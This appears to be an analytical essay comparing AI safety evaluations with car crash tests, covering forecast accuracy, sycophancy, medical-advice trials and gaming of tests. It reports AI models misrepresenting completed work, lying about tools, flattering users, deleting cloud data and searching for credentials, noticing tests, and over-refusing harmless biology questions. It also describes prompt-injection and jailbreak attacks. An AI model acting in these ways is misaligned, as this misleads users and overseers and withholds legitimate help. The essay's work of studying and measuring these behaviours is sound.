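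The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so flaws in the simulation must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search returns different results a month later and an agent may need files that no longer exist.

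This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its simulation but can't control what users ask. However, the finding comes from successive versions of one product, whose users did much the same things throughout. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would hold for a new model that can do far more than the last.

For the typical category of misbehaviour, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next, which helps to explain why small changes were so hard to predict. Some of the weekly variation may be due to OpenAI's own adjustments, such as changes to the standing instructions it gives the model. For the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger than the weekly variation. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, and the researchers checked it against traffic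 from 12 to 26 March. They now think more recent conversations might have worked better.

### The same test with public conversations

Only OpenAI could have done this study, because no one else has the conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots by outside researchers, notes that little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried replaying conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

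Three of the new models answered 100,000 of these old WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. This is better than chance, but an outside auditor relying on them would pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

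Sheahan and Carroll, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65 across all categories and models, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by real rate. Comparing these rankings is more informative, because they can't match merely because some kinds of misbehaviour are more common than others. The average rank correlation was 0.57, far higher than chance would produce. The WildChat rates therefore reflected real differences between the models, but not reliably enough to rank models with similar rates.

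GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in WildChat conversations as it had in real use, even though this misbehaviour didn't exist when people wrote those conversations.

WildChat was much less useful for the six categories most closely connected with agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report multiplicative errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. But they also report an average error of only 3.6 across all the honesty-related categories, most of which are among the six, so the larger number probably comes from a few extreme misses or a different way of averaging. It is still plausible that WildChat is less useful for these categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and the sample contains little of the long work with tools that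 people now give to agents.

An outside auditor would also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they judge honesty. Without it, the average error for the honesty categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a model's hidden doubts are hard to detect without reading its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to read each model's responses to 10,000 prompts and report any apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two methods ranked these eleven models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 and the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

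That is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may reflect a general tendency that also governs its behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. They don't know which explanation is right, and the ranking alone isn't enough to tell. It is also possible that newer models do better on both tests. Since the other companies' real misbehaviour rates are private, this part of the work compares one test with another.

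### Sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains a much smaller comparison between a test and real use, covering sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever they say. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the version of GPT-5 that answers most questions, a drop of 64%. OpenAI also ran early A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. In a random sample of real responses from these tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

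The fixed test therefore correctly predicted the direction of the change and came close on the size of the fall. Both models in the A/B measurement were answering similar people at the same time, so a change in traffic can't explain the difference. The agreement in size is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test produced a score and the A/B measurement produced a share of responses, and the two needn't fall by the same percentage. This is also a single comparison with a very large change, on a behaviour that OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-5 to avoid.

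A few months earlier, OpenAI had released a very sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite testing it, and soon withdrew it. In OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the offline evaluations "generally looked good". OpenAI had also run A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. An A/B test that measures whether people like a model is unlikely to detect flattery, because people enjoy being flattered. OpenAI measured sycophancy directly for GPT-5.

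### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since made deployment simulation part of its system cards. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI expected real rates to be lower than the forecasts, which did not account for safeguards.

OpenAI was more confident by July, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel out. Overall, it expected about as much disallowed content as before. Two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from about 50 to 70 responses per 100,000, and responses that mishandled mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold, at which up to one comparison in ten would look significant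 by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories. It judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk.

The card's median error of 1.2 and the study's 1.5 measure different things. The 1.2 comes from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so it covers only flaws in the simulation, not changes in what users ask.

The GPT-5.6 card should also have included a comparison of April's forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real rates, but OpenAI said it had changed the simulation too much since then for the comparison to be fair. The harassment forecasts suggest how large the effect of those changes was. OpenAI forecast a rate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although it found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the gap must therefore come from the way OpenAI measured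 harassment. Williams and colleagues have written that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards", and OpenAI said it would prioritise making such checks possible in future cards.

OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents, where a simulation has to imitate tools as well as users. It can't run an unreleased model on live systems, so a second model makes up the results of the agent's commands. In the original study, another model tried to tell real from simulated work by agents inside OpenAI. At first it mistook simulated work for real work in only 11.6% of pairs. Williams and colleagues then gave the tool simulator a copy of the code from the time, the record of what had originally happened, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the model couldn't tell the two apart.

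For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. That difference is too large to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. The simulation was somewhat less realistic than the original study's, with simulated work passing for real in 42.6% of pairs, and Astra's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than Sol's. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about the risk of using Astra within the company, where the tasks came from, and cautions against reading it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. Both counts come from simulations, so the predicted halving of severe misbehaviour still has to be checked against Astra's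 behaviour in real use.

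## From a bad answer to a harmed person

Even if OpenAI could perfectly forecast the rate of every kind of misbehaviour, it would not know how many people were harmed. A bad grade on a response, like a bad reading from a crash-test dummy, is evidence of harm only once someone has shown how often people get hurt when the grade or reading is bad. Car researchers have studied that link for decades with mixed success, but AI researchers have barely started.

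### What a dummy reading means

Car researchers express the link as a risk curve, a formula that converts a dummy reading into a probability of injury. The head injury criterion (HIC), for example, summarises how violently the dummy's head accelerates over the worst 15 milliseconds or less of the crash. Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues, in *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk*, give this curve for a head injury of AIS level 3 or above:

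risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3.39 + 200/HIC − 0.00372 × HIC))

A HIC of 500 gives a risk of about 13%, and a HIC of 250 gives about 4%. Halving the reading therefore cuts the risk by roughly 70%, a figure that can't be worked out from the readings alone.

A risk curve can also be badly wrong. Mueller and colleagues, who worked at IIHS, checked the HIC curve and the curve for a newer measure, the brain injury criterion (BrIC), which depends on how fast the head rotates. HIC goes back to experiments on human cadavers, while the BrIC curve comes from animal experiments that researchers scaled to humans with computer models of the brain. They applied both curves to 138 IIHS frontal tests, then looked up how many drivers had serious head injuries in similar real crashes at least as severe.

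| Risk of a serious head injury | Moderate overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| HIC curve | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| BrIC curve | 27% | 32% |
| Real crashes | 1.2% | 4.6% |

The BrIC curve was too high by a factor of about 22 for one type of crash and 7 for the other. The HIC curve came much closer to the real rates, though it ranked the two types in the wrong order. The real rates are based on only 17 seriously injured drivers, so the true order is also uncertain. Without the crash records, researchers would have had little basis for choosing between a risk of 4% and one of 27%.

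NHTSA explained in a 2008 Federal Register notice that Euro NCAP, IIHS and the Japanese programme used sliding scales instead of curves. These scales convert readings into points without equating them to a probability of injury. AI safety scores are at best like those sliding scales. Yu and colleagues point out that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because the scale is typically unvalidated.

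An AI equivalent of the risk curve would give the probability that a person comes to harm after a certain kind of response, compared with what would have happened otherwise. No AI safety score appears to have one. Yu and colleagues have sketched the arithmetic for a harm that courts measure in money, using an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, on an imaginary medium-sized platform:

- the model fails on 0.6% of attempts to make it reproduce copyrighted text
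- about 1% of queries are attempts of that kind
- about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit
- the platform handles 3.6 million queries a year
- the average award is $31,591

Multiplying these numbers gives an expected cost of about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer this as an illustration, accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Only the first number comes from a safety test, and an error in any of the others would change the answer just as much. For physical or psychological harm, the hardest number to find is the share of bad responses that lead to harm, which corresponds to the 0.2% in this example.

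### Medical advice with a person in the loop

The best evidence on what happens between a model's answer and a person's decision is a randomised trial of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and reported the results in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, released as a preprint in April 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

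Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant then played the patient. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

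They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which did well, at least at naming conditions. The table shows how often each model was right on its own and how often it mentioned a relevant condition when a participant asked the questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
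| Relevant condition, in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot did far worse than the models. In every chatbot group, they listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

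Participants often gave the models incomplete information, and they had trouble using what the models told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message left out something important, though in seven of those the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

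A standard test would have given little warning of this. Bean and colleagues matched 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, to the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the scenario right.

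Simulated users were not a much better guide. Bean and colleagues had another AI model play the patient in 300 conversations, and these simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten or none chose the right course of action. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict the participants' accuracy on the ten scenarios from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a 10-point difference for real people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for conditions. Ten scenarios are few for fitting a line, but the margins of error exclude 1 in all six cases.

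OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids part of this problem by replaying real people's messages, but it stops before the user has decided anything.

The trial also has limits. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache could describe it in more detail than someone reading from a card. The trial measured decisions about imaginary patients, which is closer to measuring harm than grading responses is, but still doesn't measure harm. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether the higher benchmark scores of newer models will help real users. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a February 2026 study of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which showed crisis alerts inconsistently when a user described specific plans for self-harm. That study also used prepared cases, so it doesn't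 show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot's help.

### An update that users liked

In the medical trial, people benefited less from the chatbots than the tests suggested they would. OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy, which turned out to be the problem, as the company explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In the update, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

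Before release, OpenAI tested the model's skill at mathematics, coding and chat, along with its personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. The offline evaluations and the A/B tests, which tracked ratings, preferences and usage, gave good results. Some expert testers were uneasy, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, partly because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' unease. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on emotional reliance, but no test in its release process tracked either.

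OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage data, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many of them acted on an impulse that the model had encouraged, or what harm, if any, resulted.

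A later experiment supports the obvious explanation for the good A/B results, that people enjoy being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without telling them which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

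Early crash ratings similarly left out whiplash. When Euro NCAP first tested seats for whiplash protection in 2008, only five of 25 did well and eight did badly. Three of those eight came from cars that had earned five stars for protecting adults that same year (Autobiz, *First rear impact whiplash test*). The new test covered only rear impacts, which account for 44% of the whiplash injuries that cause permanent impairment, according to a finding cited in *Long-term whiplash-associated disorders, sickness absence, and disability pension following rear-end car crashes* (Elrud, Friberg and colleagues, 2026).

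Insurers could still measure what the early ratings had missed, because people with whiplash file claims. But when a chatbot talks someone into a rash decision, that person usually has nobody to file a claim with.

### A million people a week

Exposure is easier to count than harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts that at more than a million people, out of over 800 million weekly users. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking appeared in 0.05% of messages.

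These estimates are rough because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the signs are so rare that false alarms can outnumber real cases. A detector strict enough to avoid most false alarms would miss many people at risk.

OpenAI also measured undesired responses, which fell substantially after an update to GPT-5, both on its challenging tests and in its estimates from real traffic. The middle column below gives the failure rates on the tests before and after the update, with the percentage fall.

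| Topic | Failures on challenging tests | Fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% (down 89%) | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% (down 61%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% (down 94%) | About 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change in all three cases but overestimated the improvement in two. The close match for suicide and self-harm is partly luck, because the real-traffic figure also reflects safeguards that OpenAI added around the model. The percentages also depend on judgments about which responses are undesired, and clinicians who judged the same responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

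None of this shows what happened to the users. OpenAI published the percentage fall in bad responses but not the number that remained, and it reported no outcomes such as suicide attempts or hospital visits. Even with those records, linking outcomes to the chatbot's responses would be difficult. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at higher risk than most, so a later attempt would not show that the chatbot contributed. If a good response prevented an attempt, the records would not show it.

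Yu and colleagues estimated potential harm from exposure by combining test results with assumptions about how many American teenagers use each chatbot and how often they raise each problem. For scenarios about suicide attempts, the estimated burden from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The gap comes from the assumption that ChatGPT has about 20 times as many of these users as Claude. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower estimated burden. Yu and colleagues state that their figures do not represent observed clinical harm.

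### Linking behaviour to outcomes

A few studies from 2026 have measured both what a chatbot did and how its users fared. The most informative is by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned the chatbot's behaviour at random. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Afterwards, the sycophantic chatbot's users rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot's users, though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure as exploratory, but the random assignment makes it likely that sycophancy caused the difference. Their result is roughly a first point on a risk curve, though for a mild outcome.

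*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) studied what a chatbot did when nobody was controlling its behaviour turn by turn. It used a trial in which people planned their careers over four days, either by talking to GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to GPT-4o ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. To find out why, the researchers coded all 17,930 turns of conversation and linked them to the participants' survey answers.

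The developers had told the chatbot not to be overly agreeable, but in the larger study it praised or validated participants in 52% of its turns. The amount of praise had no detectable link to any outcome. Of 32 tests relating the chatbot's behaviour to how participants felt at the end, only one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, participants whom the chatbot asked more often to make a decision had more doubts about their plans. An increase of one standard deviation in these requests went with 0.25 standard deviations more doubt (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36).

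Nepal and colleagues do not claim that the requests caused the doubt. The chatbot usually asked again when someone hesitated, so indecisive people would have received more requests and had more doubts even if the requests had no effect. In the smaller study, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. The result is still awkward for anyone who relies on graded responses, because the script for each activity directed the chatbot to get a decision. A grader checking the responses against that script would have objected to the praise and approved of the requests.

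The two studies' differing findings about flattery are probably compatible. Nepal and colleagues had complete data for 107 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. The two studies also measured different outcomes.

Evidence of more serious harm comes from medical records. Danish researchers searched the records of more than 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* reports that the researchers stressed this doesn't show a direct causal link, but thought they had found only a small fraction of the cases. Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give a rate of harm, because chatbot use appears in the records only if a patient mentions it and a clinician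 writes it down.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Developers could reply that the rate of bad outputs is the best proxy available and lets them act before anyone is hurt. For many decisions, that is right. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because of how the model behaved, and waiting for a count of the people harmed would have been indefensible. Developers also don't need a risk curve to decide that a chatbot shouldn't give a suicidal person instructions for suicide.

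The proxy is a much weaker guide to which behaviour a developer should fix or how much safer a product has become. A 65% fall in bad responses about suicide might prevent many deaths or very few, depending on which responses improved and who received them. A developer with time to fix only one fault in the career chatbot would probably have chosen to fix the praise.

In 2008, several commenters urged NHTSA to put dummies in the back seat for its frontal rating. NHTSA had tried adult dummies there, but the preliminary results did not match what happened in real crashes. It kept back-seat dummies out of the ratings and called for more research, even though back-seat passengers were getting hurt. AI developers could likewise use rates of bad answers to find and fix faults, but not present them as estimates of harm until someone has checked them against outcomes.

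Some of that checking can happen before release. A trial like the one by Bean and colleagues shows what people decide to do after talking to the model, though not how many are injured. Neither the benchmark nor the simulated patients predicted those decisions. Such a trial is also cheap by the standards of AI development. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total.

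## Designing to the test

Once a safety score affects sales or release dates, developers have a reason to raise it. They can make the product safer in general, make it safer only under the conditions of the test, or cheat. The score alone doesn't show which they did. Repeating the test under slightly different conditions can distinguish a general improvement from one limited to the test. Cheating is harder to detect, and someone outside the team usually has to inspect the tested product and the raw data to find it.

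### One side of the car

After IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because many cars carry only a driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports how seven small SUVs with good ratings performed when engineers crashed the passenger side at the same speed. In the table, "intrusion" means how far the crash pushed parts of the car into the cabin.

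| Model | Passenger-side result | Same appearance on both sides | Extra intrusion on the passenger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Slight |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Almost none |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slight |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantial |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantial |
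| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches |

The RAV4's door came open, and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that these two cars had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side only. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests.

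Ordinary differences between a car's two sides can't explain the RAV4's result, although the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide needs both sides to be strong. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and nobody routinely ran it on the right side, where the RAV4 was weak.

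David Zuby, then the chief research officer of IIHS, said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so it would be unfair to call this a trick. The later study of small overlap ratings and driver deaths found that drivers did benefit. But the improvement was narrower than a buyer would assume from a "good" rating, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014.

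IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (IIHS, 2017) reports that, of the other three cars, one was rated acceptable and two marginal. None had a marginal or poor structure, and the most common problem was now the airbags. The comparison with the seven SUVs is loose because these cars were newer and of a different class. But Becky Mueller, who ran the tests, thought some manufacturers had paid attention to the 2016 results, because many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test. Some differences between the sides remained, as in the Mazda 6, which earned a good rating even though intrusion reached 9 inches on the passenger side, compared with 5 inches on the driver's side.

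In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both the driver and passenger sides. When the driver-side test began, only about 10% were rated good on that side.

Crash records would have been slow to reveal the weak passenger sides. American federal databases lack the detail to identify small overlap crashes, and passenger seats are often empty, which leaves fewer injuries to count. Seven laboratory crashes were enough to expose the weakness. Testing under conditions close to those of the original test can therefore show that an improvement is narrow years before field records do.

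### Crashes milder than the test

A fixed test speed could cause the same problem. Early critics of Euro NCAP worried that manufacturers would make cars safer in severe crashes but less safe in mild ones, for example by building the front too stiff to give way at low speed.

Lie and Tingvall looked for this in their Swedish data. The police had not recorded speeds, so Lie and Tingvall used the weights of the cars instead. When a 1,300 kg car hits another at a closing speed of 100 km/h, its speed changes by about 43 km/h if the other car weighs 1,000 kg, and by about 58 km/h if the other car weighs 1,800 kg. Sorting crashes by the weight of the other car therefore sorts them roughly by severity. They used this to plot relative injury risk against relative change of speed.

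Lie and Tingvall had too few crashes to draw a curve for each star rating, so they compared three- and four-star cars with two-star and unrated ones. The better-rated cars had a lower risk of severe or fatal injury across the whole range of crash severity, and their advantage seemed to grow in more severe crashes. Their risk matched the other group's when the change of speed was about 12% greater. Lie and Tingvall found no sign that the better-rated cars injured more people in milder crashes.

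However, the range extended only 15% to 20% either side of the average change of speed. If that average was 50 km/h, the curves covered crashes from roughly 40 to 60 km/h and could not have revealed a design that hurt people at 25 km/h. Lie and Tingvall acknowledged that the method missed very mild crashes and wanted researchers to keep watching for the problem.

How much a narrow range matters depends on how severe the crashes that hurt people are. In *How the 64.4km/h (40mi/h) Frontal Offset Deformable Barrier Crash Test*, Aylor, Nolan and colleagues estimated crash severity from the damage to 232 cars in the IIHS moderate overlap test, using the software that American investigators use for real crashes. The average estimate was a change of speed of 44 km/h. In similar real crashes, just under 80% of serious injuries and slightly more than 60% of deaths happened at or below that severity.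 These shares are rough, because the software's estimates ranged from 27 to 74 km/h even though every car went through the same test. Still, if protection at the test speed carries over to milder crashes, the test covers most serious injuries but does not cover more than a third of deaths.

### Daihatsu's falsified tests

The Japanese carmaker Daihatsu falsified certification tests, which governments use to decide whether a model may go on sale. In April 2023, it admitted that it had improperly modified the front door lining for the side-collision tests of four models meant for overseas markets (Daihatsu, 2023). It had already sold 88,123 of these cars, most under the Toyota name. A passenger-side crash or a risk curve would not necessarily have exposed the falsification.

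*調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), the summary of findings by Daihatsu's Independent Third-Party Committee, reports that testers had cut notches into the back of the plastic lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The cars on sale had no such notches. The committee found another 174 irregularities, the oldest from 1989. In 28 cases staff had tampered with the car or the equipment, in 143 they had entered false information in the test records, and in three they had manipulated the original data.

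In one group of side-collision tests, staff used a timer to set off the airbags because the control unit that should have detected the crash was not ready. Those tests could show whether the airbags would protect someone if they opened at the right moment, but not whether they would open. Staff had also submitted a test of one side of a car as a test of the other. Some of the falsehoods did not make the car look better. In one pedestrian test, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, which made the test harder to pass, and staff recorded a lower speed to avoid having to explain.

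The committee blamed managers who had pushed for short development times without guarding against cheating. Certification came last in a schedule with no slack, and the few cars available for crash tests had to pass the first time. Staff who took shortcuts generally believed the cars were safe.

That belief was mostly right. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) lists 64 affected models and announces that Daihatsu and Toyota had suspended shipments. Japan's transport ministry then tested whether the cars met the legal standards. Daihatsu's *Regarding the Publication of the Verification Results of Standard Conformity* reports that all but three models in the last group the ministry checked met them. The three were versions of one small truck whose battery could come loose in a rear-end collision, a fault unrelated to the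 falsified tests.

A falsified test therefore leaves everyone outside the company not knowing whether the car is safe, but it doesn't prove that the car is dangerous. If the car is sound, injury records may never expose the cheating. At Daihatsu, a report to an outside body exposed it. The department that ran most of the crash tests had also written the reports and filled in the official records, and nobody checked the reports against the records. The committee recommended separating these jobs and checking the records routinely.

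For models that a manufacturer expects to do well on the passenger side, IIHS accepts the manufacturer's own video and data, and audits some of those results with its own tests. Outside auditors usually don't check AI developers' in-house safety tests in this way.

### Tests that almost every model passes

IIHS retired its roof strength test in 2022. By then the US government had adopted a similar standard, and there was good evidence that the rise in scores had made people safer. In crash records, drivers of vehicles with good roof ratings were 34% less likely to be killed or seriously injured in a rollover than drivers of vehicles with poor ratings, according to IIHS (2025).

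AI developers retire tests much sooner. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores barely differ. OpenAI replaced its older tests of disallowed content with challenging prompts because they were relatively saturated. For Astra, it also dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. On another test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks.

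OpenAI does not report field evidence like the rollover data for the tests it retired. A score near 100% could mean either that models became safer in general or that developers trained them on very similar cases. A saturated test is still useful, because a new model that suddenly fails it has probably got worse. OpenAI rechecks old attacks on new models for this reason.

A model can also raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI suspects this explains part of the improvement in GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. On the most dangerous biology questions, Luna responded safely 98.5% of the time, up from 94.6% for its predecessor. But the share of harmless biology questions it refused rose from 1.1% to 4.2%, an increase that a test with only dangerous questions would not have shown.

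### Attacks left out of training

A held-out test uses items and methods that the developer did not use to design or train the product. OpenAI's fixed set of attack prompts, written to get past earlier GPT models, was partly held out, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data for Astra.

OpenAI published only the combined scores, but these set limits on the scores for the held-out half. In high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks. Even if all its failures were in the held-out half, it refused 94.6% of the attacks there. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% overall, so it can't have refused more than 11.6% of the held-out half. The table gives these limits for all five categories, ignoring sampling error.

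| Category | Sol, all attacks | Astra, all attacks | Sol, held-out half | Astra, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | At most 11.6% | At least 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | At most 20.6% | At least 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | At most 43.2% | At least 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | At most 96.6% | At least 96.6% |
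| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | Up to 100% | At least 83.0% |

In the first three categories, Astra's improvement must have carried over to the held-out attacker. The combined scores can't show whether it did for cybersecurity, but OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the two halves separately.

Even the held-out half is a fixed list of attacks written against older models. Scores on fixed lists generally overstate how well a model will withstand people who adapt to its answers, so OpenAI also used attackers that could change their approach over several turns. It had kept these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra did better against them than earlier models had.

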